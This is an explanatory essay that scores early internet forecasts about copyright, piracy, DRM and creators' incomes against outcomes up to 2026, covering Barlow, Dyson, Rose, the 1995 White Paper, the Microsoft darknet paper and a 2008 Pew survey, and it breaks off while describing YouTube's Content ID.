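# How well early internet forecasts about copyright, piracy and creators' incomes held up

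## The forecasts and how to score them

Between about 1994 and 2010, as the internet spread from universities into homes, many people forecast how it would affect the industries that depend on selling copies of music, books, news and scholarly journals. Some expected copyright to collapse, others expected software locks to save it, and some doubted that unpaid volunteers could write an encyclopedia worth consulting. Most of these forecasts can now be checked against events up to 2026. Checking them requires fixed scoring rules, because readers can disagree about whether a loosely worded forecast came true. It also requires some understanding of why computer files alarmed people more than photocopiers or cassette recorders had.

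### Why free copies looked like a break with the past

Copyright is the legal right to control the copying and distribution of a work for a limited term. In the United States it also covers adapting the work and performing or displaying it in public. The main exception is fair use, which courts decide by weighing factors such as the harm a use does to the work's market. Copyright lets a publisher charge more for a copy than the copy costs to make, and the difference pays for the writing or recording.

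Economists call the cost of making one more copy the marginal cost. Suppose an album costs $100,000 to record and each disc costs $1 to press and ship. A label that sells 10,000 discs has to take in $11 on each to break even, $10 for the recording and $1 for the disc. A pirate who copies the disc has no recording to pay for and can sell at a little over $1. Copyright lets the label sue the pirate, and the price of a pressing plant keeps the number of pirates small. When the album becomes a file, the $1 falls to almost nothing, and anybody with a computer can give the album away without a pressing plant.

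Music is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's listening leaves just as much for everyone else. Discs are rival, because two people in different houses can't play the same one at once, and the label made its money selling discs. Files remove that limit. Any price above zero then excludes people who would have enjoyed the album and whose copies would have cost nobody anything, but a price of zero leaves the $100,000 cost unpaid. Most of the early forecasts were essentially guesses about who, if anyone, would pay it.

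Mike Godwin, chief counsel of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that campaigns for civil liberties online, explained the legal worry in a 1993 magazine article that researchers at Elon University in North Carolina later collected. Godwin argued that copyright had always depended on a "bottleneck". Printing and photocopying cost money, so most readers found it easier to buy a magazine than to copy a story out of it. Without the bottleneck, the law has to restrain millions of readers, when before it mostly had to restrain printers. *The Intellectual Property Renaissance in Cyberspace*, an article by the lawyer Eric Schlachter from the internet's first commercial years, added that a digital copy of a copy does not degrade, so nobody needs to return to the authorised seller for a good one. Users could also hide their names, and many did not know what the law forbade.

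Competition tends to push prices down towards marginal cost, and Schlachter set out four things that might happen when that cost is zero. Producers might quit for lack of revenue. They might charge each user according to willingness to pay. The textbook theory might fail online. Or producers might give the work away and earn their money on something sold alongside it, as in the old story of Gillette giving away razors to sell blades. Schlachter favoured the last, and pointed to the "staggering" quantity of material already online despite the piracy. But much of the free material on Schlachter's list was trial software, search engines and magazines funded by advertising, and it does not follow that anyone would finance a film that way.

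Senator Patrick Leahy warned a congressional hearing in 1995 that without updated copyright law, owners would keep their work offline and the network would stall because it had nothing worth reading. The testimony is in Elon University's *The Story Behind the 2004 Survey Questions*.

### Who made the forecasts

Almost everyone in this argument had a stake in the outcome. In Pew Research Center's *Why Predictions Matter* (2005), the communications professor Janna Quitney Anderson wrote that people who try to foresee the effects of a new technology often hope to profit from it, and that many others hope early warning will lead to better social choices.

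Activists such as Godwin and John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the same group, wanted an open internet, and a forecast that nobody could enforce copyright was also an argument against trying. Lawyers stood to gain clients and a reputation in a new field. They also tended to give advice with their forecasts; Schlachter, for example, warned that fitting copyright law to the internet would do harm. Academic economists probably had the least money at stake, though surprising results are easier to publish than dull ones. Market-research firms such as Forrester sold forecasts to companies that needed figures for their budgets, and consultants and investors such as Esther Dyson had advice to sell. Trade bodies for record labels, film studios and publishers wanted stricter laws, and forecasts of large losses helped their case. A forecaster's interests give some idea of the likely direction of any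 error, though they don't make the forecast wrong.

Few of these people had much reason to go back and check their forecasts. In *How accurate are your forecasts?* (2009), professional futurists admitted that this was true of their own trade. The forecasts often belong to the client, who decides whether to act on them at about the time they arrive, so the eventual outcome hardly matters to either side. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, working on behalf of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts reaching ten years or more. Even for the most prominent studies, Muehlhauser found no sign that the forecasters or their funders had ever checked the results.

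### The marks

The same rules apply to every forecast. Each entry gives the source, the date, the horizon (the time between the forecast and the date it names) and the claim in measurable form. It then gets a mark on each of four points.

| Point | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The outcome moved the way the forecaster expected | One part of a compound claim moved that way and another did not | It moved the other way, or stayed put |
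| Size | The outcome lies within a quarter of the figure given | It lies within a factor of two | It lies further off |
| Timing | The outcome came by the stated date | It came late, with a delay factor of two or less | The delay factor is above two, or the outcome has not come |
| Mechanism | The cause the forecaster named did most of the work | That cause contributed, but others mattered as much or more | That cause played no real part |

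The fourth possible mark is "too vague to score". It is used when the forecaster gave nothing to check, such as a loss with no figure or a collapse with no date.

The delay factor is the time an outcome took divided by the time the forecaster allowed for it. A forecast made in 2000 that half of all homes would own some device by 2005 allowed five years. If the share reached half in 2008, the delay factor is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 and the timing is partly right. If it reached half in 2011, the factor is 11 ÷ 5 = 2.2 and the timing is wrong. A forecast whose date is still in the future gets no timing mark. For example, Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote in 1994 that copyright law in its familiar form would be dead in 50 years, so his forecast runs until 2044.

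The mark for size needs to be read alongside the mark for direction. If yearly sales of $10 billion are forecast to fall to $8 billion, any outcome from $6 billion to $10 billion counts as right on size. The forecast would pass on size even if sales never changed, and only the mark for direction would show the mistake.

These cut-offs are conventions, and other studies use different ones. Carie Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Under the rules above, a forecast still counts as right if the event happens years early, which favors cautious forecasters. Mullins also had a grade for partial success. A forecast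 that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency was "partially realized" when they reached 36%.

That study shows how much work marking takes. Mullins's team drew 761 assessable forecasts from 16 old reports on subjects from population to space technology, and could verify only 435. Even with a written lexicon for vague terms, 41% of those needed at least moderate interpretation. About a third of the 435 succeeded. Forecasts about the economy did worst, with 17 successes out of 91, but more than half of those forecasts came from scenario exercises, which may partly explain the result. Mullins concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, did not find its model of a random guess convincing.

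The four points are worth marking separately because forecasts get them wrong for different reasons. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found that experts were best at judging whether an event would happen and quantitative methods were best at judging when. Forecasts about artificial intelligence show a similar pattern. The annual *State of AI Report* (2026) has marked 69 of its own short-range forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, and attributes the misses more to timing than to direction. Its score is 48% counting only full hits and 57% with half credit for partials, a difference of nine points. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses roughly the inverse of a delay factor. It found that measurable AI progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed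 in the group's scenario, which would mean a delay factor of roughly 1.5 if that pace held.

Many early statements are too vague to score. In 1994 Lance Hoffman, a computer security expert at George Washington University, asked a Toronto newspaper, "Does copyright have a chance?", and answered that under the economic and social pressures it "may not". Elon University files this as a prediction, but it has no date or figure, and no outcome could contradict it. Constance Book and Michael Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, collected 244 forecasts and predictions from the American press of 1993 to 1995 and decided not to grade them because most were worded in ways that made measurement impossible.

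### Probabilities, and the lack of them

When forecasters state probabilities, we can judge them more finely than as right or wrong. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

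Good calibration alone proves little. As Muehlhauser points out, anyone can look well calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that might well arrive before 2000 and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. About 45 came true, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). If the remark amounts to 90% confidence in each item, the 45 hits score 0.01 each and the 55 misses 0.81, for an average of 0.45. Answering 50% to everything would have earned a better score of 0.25. For comparison, when Open Philanthropy checked its own staff's forecasts, events given a probability of 10% or less had happened 12% of the time.

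We can count how often the early internet forecasters were right, but we mostly can't tell whether they were right as often as they expected to be, because almost none of them gave probabilities. Researchers at Elon University searched for predictions using a list of words likely to appear near one. The most common was "will", and others included "likely", "inevitable" and "only a matter of time". Muehlhauser notes that people use such words for hugely varying degrees of confidence. Being right half the time is respectable for someone who claimed 50% confidence but dreadful for someone who claimed 90%. The count also depends on how hard the questions were. If a forecaster only has to say whether something will rise or fall, random guessing would be right about half the time, so a correct forecast of direction is worth less than a correct forecast of size.

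### Where the old forecasts come from

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is the obvious place to look for early expectations. It holds more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people, all from 1990 to 1995. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, Lee Rainie of the Pew Internet & American Life Project suggested the idea in 2001. The model was Ithiel de Sola Pool's 1983 study of what people had expected of the telephone. Anderson led the work in 2003 with 65 undergraduates, and Elon and Pew paid for it.

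The team spent a month drawing up a list of 200 "Internet personalities" (Pew puts it at 400 experts) and eight months searching books, newspaper archives and the web for those names. According to Elon University, they recorded any forecast they found, whoever had made it, from nearly 500 publications. Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who had each written a book about the digital future, were slightly over-represented. Many of the statements had passed through a reporter or editor first. The researchers did not mark any of them as accurate or mistaken, because in 2003 it was too soon to judge most of them.

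The sample is large, but it only includes people who had a platform. Book and Frontani cite research in which high-school seniors judged whether a technology would succeed as well as industry experts and academics did, but forecasts by high-school seniors don't get published. Starting from a list of personalities adds to the bias, because the list dates from 2003, when it was already clear who had become well known. On digital copying, Elon's researchers found that the statements leaned towards free copying, with Kelly, Dyson and Barlow as the big names. Magazine editors in 1994 had less reason to publish someone who thought the record business would get by.

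Retelling narrows the sample further. Elon's own page of highlights, *The Top 20 Edgy/Incisive Internet Quotes of 1990-1995*, includes about one in every 210 statements in its collection. Muehlhauser describes the same habit in arguments over forecasting itself, where believers list a few old forecasts that look prescient and sceptics list a few that failed badly. Striking forecasts get repeated whether they were right or wrong, while dull ones drop out, even if they were roughly accurate.

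A tally of well-known forecasts therefore probably shows a worse record than a tally of all forecasts would, because a striking forecast usually departs from the existing trend, and most trends do not change when predicted. The size of the gap is unknown. Even a deliberate look back does not remove the selection problem. Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) revisited forecasts that experts had made between 2005 and 2011 about life in 2020 and found many of them accurate, but the university chose the eight trends it examined after 2020 had begun.

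## Copyright's predicted decline

In March 1994, John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the rock band the Grateful Dead who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, predicted in his *Wired* essay *The Economy of Ideas* that copyright and patent law would be "a smoking heap sometime in the next decade". Esther Dyson, who edited a newsletter for the computer industry, replied that the law would survive but that content would become too cheap for creators to live on selling it. Lance Rose, a lawyer, thought copyright would work about as well online as it did in street markets. All three accepted that copying would become easy, but they disagreed about whether the law needs a physical object to act on and whether people pay for things they could get free.

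### Barlow's wine without bottles

The essay also circulated as "Selling Wine Without Bottles", the title under which the Duke law professor James Boyle reprinted it, with replies from legal scholars, in *The Past and Future of the Internet* (2019). Barlow began from the rule that copyright covers the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. In practice the law applied once the expression was in an object such as a book, so it protected the bottle and not the wine. That worked because of Mike Godwin's "bottleneck" and also, Barlow added, because counterfeiters had to move their goods where somebody might see them. Barlow went further than Godwin, arguing that there is no bottle once works travel as signals between computers. He did not believe that lawyers could stretch the old rules to fit.

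Barlow had two other reasons for the forecast. An online sale between Asia and Europe has no single location, so it is unclear whose courts should hear a dispute. People were also already ignoring the law. When Barlow asked audiences to raise their hands if they had no unauthorised software on their hard disks, no more than a tenth ever did. He believed that when law and custom differ that much, custom prevails. He expected companies to fight back in court, and thought their legal departments might restrict speech more than governments did.

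Barlow expected trade in information to continue without copyright law. He argued that demand for a singer can rise as more people know a song. The Grateful Dead had let fans tape their concerts since the early 1970s and had become the biggest concert draw in America. Barlow therefore expected the information trade to depend more on "relationship" than on possession, with customers paying as if for tickets to a continuous show. Some would pay for service, as clients pay a lawyer on retainer. Sellers would use encryption to control who got the newest material first, though Barlow knew that a paying customer who unlocked a file could give it to everyone else. The essay ended with several statements that he thought would not look silly in fifty years, including that protection would depend "far more on ethics and technology than on law".

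Barlow gave good reasons to expect copying to spread, but much weaker ones to expect that copyright law would have nothing left to act on. He mentioned that music publishers were suing CompuServe, an online service whose subscribers had uploaded songs, and thought the company probably should not be liable because it could not police so many users. But a company like CompuServe has an office and a bank account. If courts can hold such companies liable for what passes through their services, copyright owners can enforce their rights without controlling physical copies.

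Barlow may not have meant all of this as a forecast. Cindy Cohn, who runs the foundation, quotes him in Boyle's collection as saying that "a good way to invent the future is to predict it". But the ten-year date can be checked whatever his motive, and in 2000 he was still forecasting the end of copyright.

### Dyson's two claims

Dyson borrowed the Grateful Dead example from Barlow in *Intellectual Property on the Net*, the December 1994 issue of her newsletter, *Release 1.0*. Barlow had already used the newsletter as an example of a product that nobody could copy, because readers paid for her point of view. By 1996 Dyson chaired the foundation Barlow had helped to start. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

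Dyson's first claim was that intellectual property laws would remain but "become less important in the scheme of things". In the July 1995 version for *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, she wrote that creators would still be able to control the pricing of their own products "under law". Readers often missed this. In *The Pattern-Recognizer*, an interview published as a book chapter, Dyson (1996) objected to being cast as an "anticopyright crackpot" and called copyright "entirely justified".

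The second claim was that competition would push prices down regardless of copyright law. Anyone could now publish, so the supply of works would grow, but people would have no more time to read or watch them. Better search would make substitutes easier to find, and many suppliers would give their work away to advertise something else. Even a photographer who could sue everyone who copied her pictures couldn't charge $200 for one if thousands of others gave away pictures nearly as good. Unlike Barlow's forecast, which needed widespread copying to defeat the law, Dyson's price forecast could come true without any illegal copying.

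Dyson expected the market to split between free material and closely guarded material sold under contract, with little in between. She advised running a content business as though the content were worthless and earning money from whatever could not be copied, such as support, selection or personal appearances. Her best example was Cygnus Support, a five-year-old company that distributed free software and charged for adapting and supporting it. Its 1994 revenue was more than $5 million. She also expected entertainers to find corporate sponsors, as Renaissance artists had found the Medici, and advertising to cover most of the cost of news. *Release 1.0* itself cost $595 a year and prohibited copying without written permission, and Dyson admitted that she still charged "the old way, I blush".

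An undated Tech Monitor report, evidently from the mid-1990s, paraphrases a bolder forecast that Dyson gave *Forbes*: copyright was dead, Disney would give away its films to sell toys, and Hollywood would end up "vastly smaller". The claim that copyright was dead contradicts what Dyson herself published, so the paraphrase is a poor basis for judging her forecasts.

### Rose's defence of the old system

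Rose replied to the pessimists in *The Emperor's Clothes Still Fit Just Fine*, published in *Wired* in February 1995. In the extracts kept by Elon University, Rose argues that record companies and publishers had never depended on stopping every infringement. Many of them reported record profits while flea markets across America sold bootleg tapes. In Rose's view, copyright only had to keep the public market free enough of piracy for owners to charge for their work. Pirates who stayed hidden could not reach many customers, and those who operated openly would be caught before they could "make a dent" in profits.

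In Elon University's extracts, Rose conceded that any college student could now send a copied work to thousands of places, anonymously and for free. But Rose expected copyright owners to soon have software agents that would search the whole network for infringing copies and remove them. Rose thought private swapping between friends could not be stopped, but that it would probably stay "small and self-limiting", and that an occasional symbolic prosecution would keep it in check.

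Rose's view on prices was close to Dyson's. He could imagine songs, books and films becoming cheap promotion for premium services such as live online concerts, but he attributed this to the glut of information rather than to any failure of copyright.

### The law after 1994

When Barlow's ten years ended in 2004, copyright law was stronger than it had been in 1994. In 1998 Congress added 20 years to copyright terms and, following a 1995 government white paper, made it illegal to break the software locks on copyrighted works. Benjamin Edelman, an economist at Microsoft, recounts in Boyle's collection that the courts then effectively shut the file-sharing services Napster (in 2001) and Grokster (in 2005), which Barlow had thought they should not do to CompuServe. Edelman's explanation is that although the misbehaviour took place online, the people responsible had bodies and assets that a court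 could reach.

The collection is a tribute to Barlow, and several contributors worked or sat on boards with him, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure. Even so, Jessica Litman, a copyright scholar at the University of Michigan, concludes that Barlow "underestimated the tenacity of legacy copyright owners". In her account, the owners first relied on encryption, which mostly failed outside video games. They had more success broadening what counts as a copy. Since 1976, American law has defined copies as "material objects", like the physical containers Barlow called bottles. But a computer must hold a file in its working memory to show or play it, and the owners persuaded some courts that this also counts as making a copy. Looking at a work online could then infringe copyright, although reading a book had never required permission.

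The owners combined this with licences. Anyone who buys a paperback may resell it, because copyright owners don't control the resale of copies they have sold. Sellers of files say they are licensing the file, not selling it, so the buyer has nothing to resell. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled for Capitol Records against ReDigi, a market for second-hand music files. Litman calls these licences "make-believe bottles" and finds that they give owners more legal control than they had over physical goods. She adds that owners can't always enforce that control in practice, since software for breaking the locks is easy to find.

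Barlow was right to warn that companies would respond to the loss of physical control with lawsuits and wider claims, but wrong to assume that they would lose those fights. He also foresaw that possession would give way to a continuing relationship between seller and customer, but he expected that relationship to replace the law. The licences Litman describes are legal documents, and the company can change or end the relationship, a power it never had over a record on a customer's shelf.

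Public opinion may have helped stop copyright terms from growing. In 1995 Peter Jaszi, a law professor who opposed the extension that became law in 1998, told a Senate panel that it was a down payment on "perpetual copyright on the installment plan". He is happy that his forecast was wrong. Nobody introduced a bill for another extension in the 2017–2018 Congress, and on 1 January 2019 American works began to enter the public domain again as their terms ran out. Two bills against foreign pirate sites had already failed in 2012. Jaszi speculates that millions of people had learned online to treat old works as raw material for new ones, and therefore cared when copyright restricted their use. Congress might also have avoided the subject because the 2012 fight had been so unpleasant.

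### Where the money comes from

In music and video, most income now comes from licensed access (a later section gives the revenue figures). Zittrain (2019), in *John Perry Barlow's Call for Persuasion over Power*, found that people subscribed to music and films "like a utility" through a few companies such as Spotify and Netflix, and copied them much less than before. Barlow's tickets to a continuous show fairly describe a Netflix subscription. But these subscriptions depend on copyright licences, because a service that streamed the same catalogue without them would soon be sued.

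Dyson's price forecast did well on one measure. A month's access to most of the music ever recorded costs about as much as a single compact disc did in the late 1990s, so the price of any one song is close to nothing. But people still pay for the songs, rather than getting them free as an advertisement for something else. Disney did not give its films away either. It sued to stop Redbox, a rental company, from reselling the download codes that came with its discs, and won a preliminary injunction in 2018. Zittrain noted that the American film industry seemed to be growing faster than the wider economy, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction of a vastly smaller Hollywood, although his evidence ends before the pandemic closed cinemas.

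Software fits Dyson's prediction much better. Companies now give away a lot of code and charge for installing, adapting and maintaining it. Red Hat, which made its money this way, bought Cygnus in 1999, and IBM offered $34 billion for Red Hat in 2018. Google gives away Android and earns its money elsewhere. Other companies keep their programs on their own computers and sell access by subscription, so pirates have no program to copy. Piracy of packaged software continued, however. A 2018 industry estimate put the value of unlicensed copies at $46.3 billion, though such estimates tend to assume that every pirate would otherwise have paid.

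Live performance also changed in the direction Dyson predicted. Tech Monitor had objected that few tours by bands such as REM or Oasis made any money, and that bands toured to sell records. Most leading acts now release records to promote their tours.

Barlow and Dyson disagreed about advertising, and Dyson was right. Barlow thought direct marketing was killing the advertising that paid for broadcasting. Dyson wrote in *Wired* that online advertising would often be tailored to the individual and of higher quality. It did become tailored. Zittrain notes that Facebook tracks what its users do in order to target them. But Dyson also expected advertisers to put creators under contract, and most of the money has instead gone to the platforms that place the advertisements. Litman observes that online companies found they could earn more by selling viewers to advertisers than by selling films to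 viewers. Dyson said in 1996 that the internet changed economies of scale "in favor of the little guy", but according to Edelman, by 2019 the leading search engine in many countries was fifty times the size of its nearest rival.

Rose was right that the police and the courts would keep the open market usable and that automatic searching for infringing copies would arrive. By the time Zittrain wrote, Facebook was scanning even private chats for links to file-sharing sites. But Rose was badly wrong to assume that people could swap files only with people they knew, as had been true of home taping. Napster, which opened in 1999, let every user search every other user's collection, so strangers could copy from each other as easily as friends. The record industry then lost a large part of its sales, and the labels went beyond symbolic lawsuits, filing thousands against individuals before giving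 up on that approach. Around 2019 an estimated 28 million people a day were still sharing files.

### Krugman's endorsement

In June 2008 the economist Paul Krugman argued in a *New York Times* column, "Bits, Bands and Books", that the forecasts of the 1990s technology gurus were coming true, though more slowly than enthusiasts had expected. His main example was Dyson. Krugman pointed to rock bands that were making up for falling record sales with concerts and merchandise, and ended the column "In the long run, we are all the Grateful Dead." He expected anything digital to become ever harder to sell "for more than a nominal price".

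Krugman's reading of the evidence was reasonable in 2008, when Dyson's forecast looked more accurate than it does now. Record sales had been falling for most of a decade, and the legal alternatives to piracy were mostly shops that sold one song at a time. But Netflix had begun streaming only the year before, and Spotify opened to the public four months after the column appeared. Many millions of people have since paid every month for material they could find free. Krugman was right that the price of a single song or film would become nominal. The Grateful Dead model fits a successful touring band, but not record labels and film studios, which still earn most of their money by licensing recordings and films.

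### The marks for Barlow, Dyson and Rose

The table has five rows for three forecasts because Barlow and Dyson each made two claims with different outcomes. Krugman's column has no row because it repeats Dyson's second claim without adding a date or a figure.

| Forecast | Horizon | Claim | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow, March 1994 | 10 years, to 2004 | Copyright and patent law collapse | Wrong | Too vague to score | Wrong | Wrong |
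| Barlow, March 1994 | 50 years, to 2044 | People pay for a continuing relationship instead of copies, and ethics and technology protect works more than law does | Partly right | Too vague to score | No mark yet | Partly right |
| Dyson, December 1994 | None given | Creators keep legal control of their work | Right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |
| Dyson, December 1994 | None given | Competition drives the price of content towards zero, and income moves to services, performance and advertising | Partly right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |
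| Rose, February 1995 | None given | Enforcement keeps the public market working and stops piracy from denting profits | Partly right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |

Some of these marks are open to argument. Barlow expected copyright law to collapse because works could be copied without physical containers. That copying happened on a larger scale than most people expected in 1994, but the law did not collapse, so the mark is "wrong" even though half the reasoning was sound. Dyson's first claim is marked "right", but it was an easy forecast because it predicted only that an existing law would stay in force. She added that the law would matter less, but in music and film it has come to matter more, and the mark would be lower if that remark counted as part of the same claim. On her second claim, the flood of new material did push prices down, but so did illegal copying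 and the bargaining power of a few large platforms. Rose gets "partly right" for mechanism because enforcement closed the big file-sharing services, but cheap and convenient legal services probably did as much to bring customers back.

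## Copy protection and automatic billing

Barlow expected copyright owners to lose control of their works, but other forecasters worried that owners would gain more control than any printer or record label had ever had. Software could lock a file, log each use and charge for it, and the law could punish anyone who broke the lock. Digital rights management (DRM) is software or hardware that limits how people can copy or use a digital file. Government lawyers forecast its effects in 1995, and Microsoft engineers did so in 2002. Pew and Elon University asked several hundred internet experts to do the same for a report published in 2008.

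### The White Paper and its critic

The Clinton administration's *Intellectual Property and the National Information Infrastructure* (1995), usually called the White Paper, argued that a single unauthorised upload could ruin the market for a work. It was written by a working group of the Information Infrastructure Task Force under Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents. The group shared Senator Leahy's fear that owners would keep their work offline, but conceded that the network could survive without these works as a communication tool and would only miss its "full potential" as a marketplace, a loss nobody can measure.

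The group expected owners to rely on passwords, encryption and hidden marks, and to attach the terms of use to the file itself. It also expected consumers to get recordings on demand from a "celestial jukebox" in "the very near future". But it saw the same weakness in encryption that Barlow had seen, so it proposed a ban on devices and services made mainly to defeat these protections. As an example of law and technology working together, it cited an act that required digital audio recorders to block copies of copies, but few consumers bought those recorders.

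Some people had told the group that fair use had no place online because software could now meter and charge for every use. The group disagreed, but in another passage it wrote that tracking and licensing might shrink fair use. It cited a court that had held Texaco liable for photocopying journal articles, partly because the company could easily have bought a licence. In a later book chapter, *The Internet Threat*, James Boyle read the White Paper as hinting that fair use was a relic of the analogue age. That reading seems harsher than the text supports.

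Pamela Samuelson, a law professor and a fellow of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Barlow had co-founded, warned in *The Copyright Grab*, a January 1996 article for *Wired*, that the public would get the network "only on a pay-per-use basis". She thought the proposals from the Clinton administration's working group on intellectual property were dangerous in combination. The group counted the temporary copy in a computer's memory as a copy, so reading a file would need permission, and so would forwarding it to a friend. If a use counted as fair only where no licence was on sale, owners could end fair use by offering a licence for everything. Digital locks would enforce the terms, and internet providers would have to police their customers because the group held them liable for whatever their customers copied.

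Samuelson also had good evidence against Lehman's premise. The Web was already growing quickly without the new rights. Software companies had once sold copy-protected programs, but customers disliked the protection and bought other programs to get around it. The companies dropped it, and the industry thrived anyway. Film studios had tried to ban the video recorder and then made a fortune selling tapes.

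### What Congress adopted

Bills based on the White Paper reached both houses of Congress that autumn, and *Copyright Proposals for the National Information Infrastructure* (Schrader, 1995) analysed them for members. The bills did not pass. Samuelson had warned that Lehman was also taking the plan to the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations body for copyright and patents, and that effort succeeded. A 1996 treaty obliged its members to protect technical locks, and Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 to comply.

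The act banned the sale of tools for breaking locks, as the White Paper had proposed. It went further and banned breaking any lock that controls access to a work, with a short list of exceptions. It also banned stripping out the data that identifies a work's owner. But Congress did not make providers liable for everything their customers copy. A site that hosts users' uploads generally owes no damages if it does not know about an infringement, removes the material when the owner complains and cuts off repeat offenders. This rule, known as the safe harbor, protects video platforms from many copyright suits (Tubefilter, 2016).

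The White Paper's main forecast was partly right. The large record labels did hold back their songs, and no popular shop sold them online until Apple opened one in April 2003. By then the DMCA had been in force for more than four years, so the lack of legal protection cannot have been the only obstacle. Meanwhile, millions of people and companies put their work online without waiting for Congress.

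### The darknet

The Microsoft engineers Biddle, England and colleagues doubted that copy protection would work even with the law behind it. Their 2002 workshop paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for every means by which people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. (The word now usually means hidden parts of the internet.) The paper assumed that some buyers of any mass-market work will be able to copy it, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link those people. If so, one customer who breaks the protection is enough to defeat it, because the unlocked copy then spreads to people who need no skill to use it.

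Biddle and colleagues thought lawsuits could still damage networks that let strangers search each other's files, because such networks have parts that a court can act against. If the big networks closed, they expected sharing to continue in smaller groups of friends. Since free copies would remain available, sellers would have to compete with them on "convenience and low cost". They thought a seller would probably earn more from songs without DRM, because buyers can do more with them. Their argument is more credible because it went against the interest of their employer, Microsoft, which sold DRM software at the time. The market-research firm Forrester also forecast that DRM would fail (see the next section).

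DVDs were an awkward counterexample in the paper. Hackers had broken their copy protection within a few years of the format's launch, yet DVDs still sold better than anyone in the industry had hoped. The engineers explained that buyers will accept copy protection if the price and terms suit them. That is reasonable, but it means copy protection can fail to stop copying without doing the seller much harm.

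### The 2008 survey

According to Elon University's *Experts and analysts assess the future of the internet* (2008), 578 experts and 618 other people answered questions about life in 2020 between December 2007 and March 2008. In one scenario, published in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III*, legislatures, courts, technology companies and media companies had put strict content controls in place. Content owners would bill users automatically, internet providers would automatically report customers who tried to evade the system, and protests about free speech would rarely succeed. Among the experts, 31% mostly agreed with the scenario, 60% mostly disagreed and 9% did not answer. The figures for all respondents were almost the same.

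Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, expected the plan to fail because companies would not agree on standards and competitors would undercut anyone who imposed strict locks. Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University, wrote that "alternative licensing regimes" would have replaced the case for DRM by 2020. The writer Nicholas Carr expected internet providers to add a monthly arts fee to their bills, which copyright holders would share according to use. Customers would get unrestricted access to most works. The social media researcher danah boyd thought people were arguing about software while manufacturers built the controls into phones and processors. She considered strict control "somewhat possible", but expected some disruption before 2020 and continuing leaks, and thought unbreakable DRM was about as likely as an end to spam.

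In one of the best answers, Jeff Jarvis, a blogger and journalism professor, wrote that copyright owners would want their work spread as widely as possible once companies could measure an audience and earn money from it.

The 31% is the share of the 578 experts who agreed with the scenario, and it doesn't show how likely they thought the scenario was. If all of them had given it a 40% chance, they would all have ticked "mostly disagree" and the share agreeing would have been zero. If they had all given it a 60% chance, the share would have been 100%.

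The wording is also a problem because the scenario combined at least four claims. Someone who gave each claim an independent 70% chance should have given all four together only 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), yet could fairly have ticked "mostly agree". Seth Finkelstein, a programmer, agreed because he thought much of the scenario had already happened. The respondents also chose to take part, so they do not represent experts in general. Pew Research Center noted that it had written the scenario to provoke responses and that the scenario was "not a formal forecast".

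### Where the locks came off and where they stayed

Music sellers were the first to give up DRM. In 2005 Sony BMG had to recall millions of CDs whose copy protection installed hidden software that left customers' computers open to attack. Apple would not let other companies use its DRM, so songs from its shop would not play on most rival players. Each sale therefore tied customers more closely to Apple and weakened the labels' bargaining position. In 2007 Amazon opened a shop selling songs without DRM. Apple announced in January 2009 that all the major labels had agreed to let it do the same, and by that spring it had removed DRM from its whole music shop.

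This fits what Biddle and colleagues had argued, as well as Varian's point about standards. The rest of the market kept copy protection. Spotify encrypts the songs its subscribers download, and those songs stop playing when the subscription ends. Netflix and its rivals encrypt their films, and most e-books from large publishers are locked to a reader's account. The makers of the main web browsers did agree on a way to play copy-protected video, and in 2017 the web's standards body approved it over the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections.

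The outcomes probably differed because customers thought they were buying different things. Someone who buys a song expects to play it on any machine, and notices the lock when it gets in the way. Subscribers who pay for a month's access never expected to keep the songs, so the lock rarely bothers them. Copies of films still often appear on pirate sites soon after release, but the lock stops ordinary subscribers from downloading the whole catalogue and then cancelling, which may be all the companies need.

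Streaming also changed pay-per-use. Another play costs a service almost nothing, so it has little reason to discourage use, and most listeners and viewers pay a flat monthly fee. The services still count every play, and in music they use the counts to divide much of the money among copyright owners. Samuelson correctly expected software to track what people read and heard. She also expected readers to pay for each use, but in practice payments based on use are mostly between companies.

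### Content ID

YouTube's Content ID, launched in 2007 shortly before the survey began, is the closest thing to the automatic billing in the 2008 scenario. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their recordings and films, and the software compares each upload with them. When it finds a match, it follows the owner's advance instruction to block the video, send the owner the video's advertising money, or only track its viewers.

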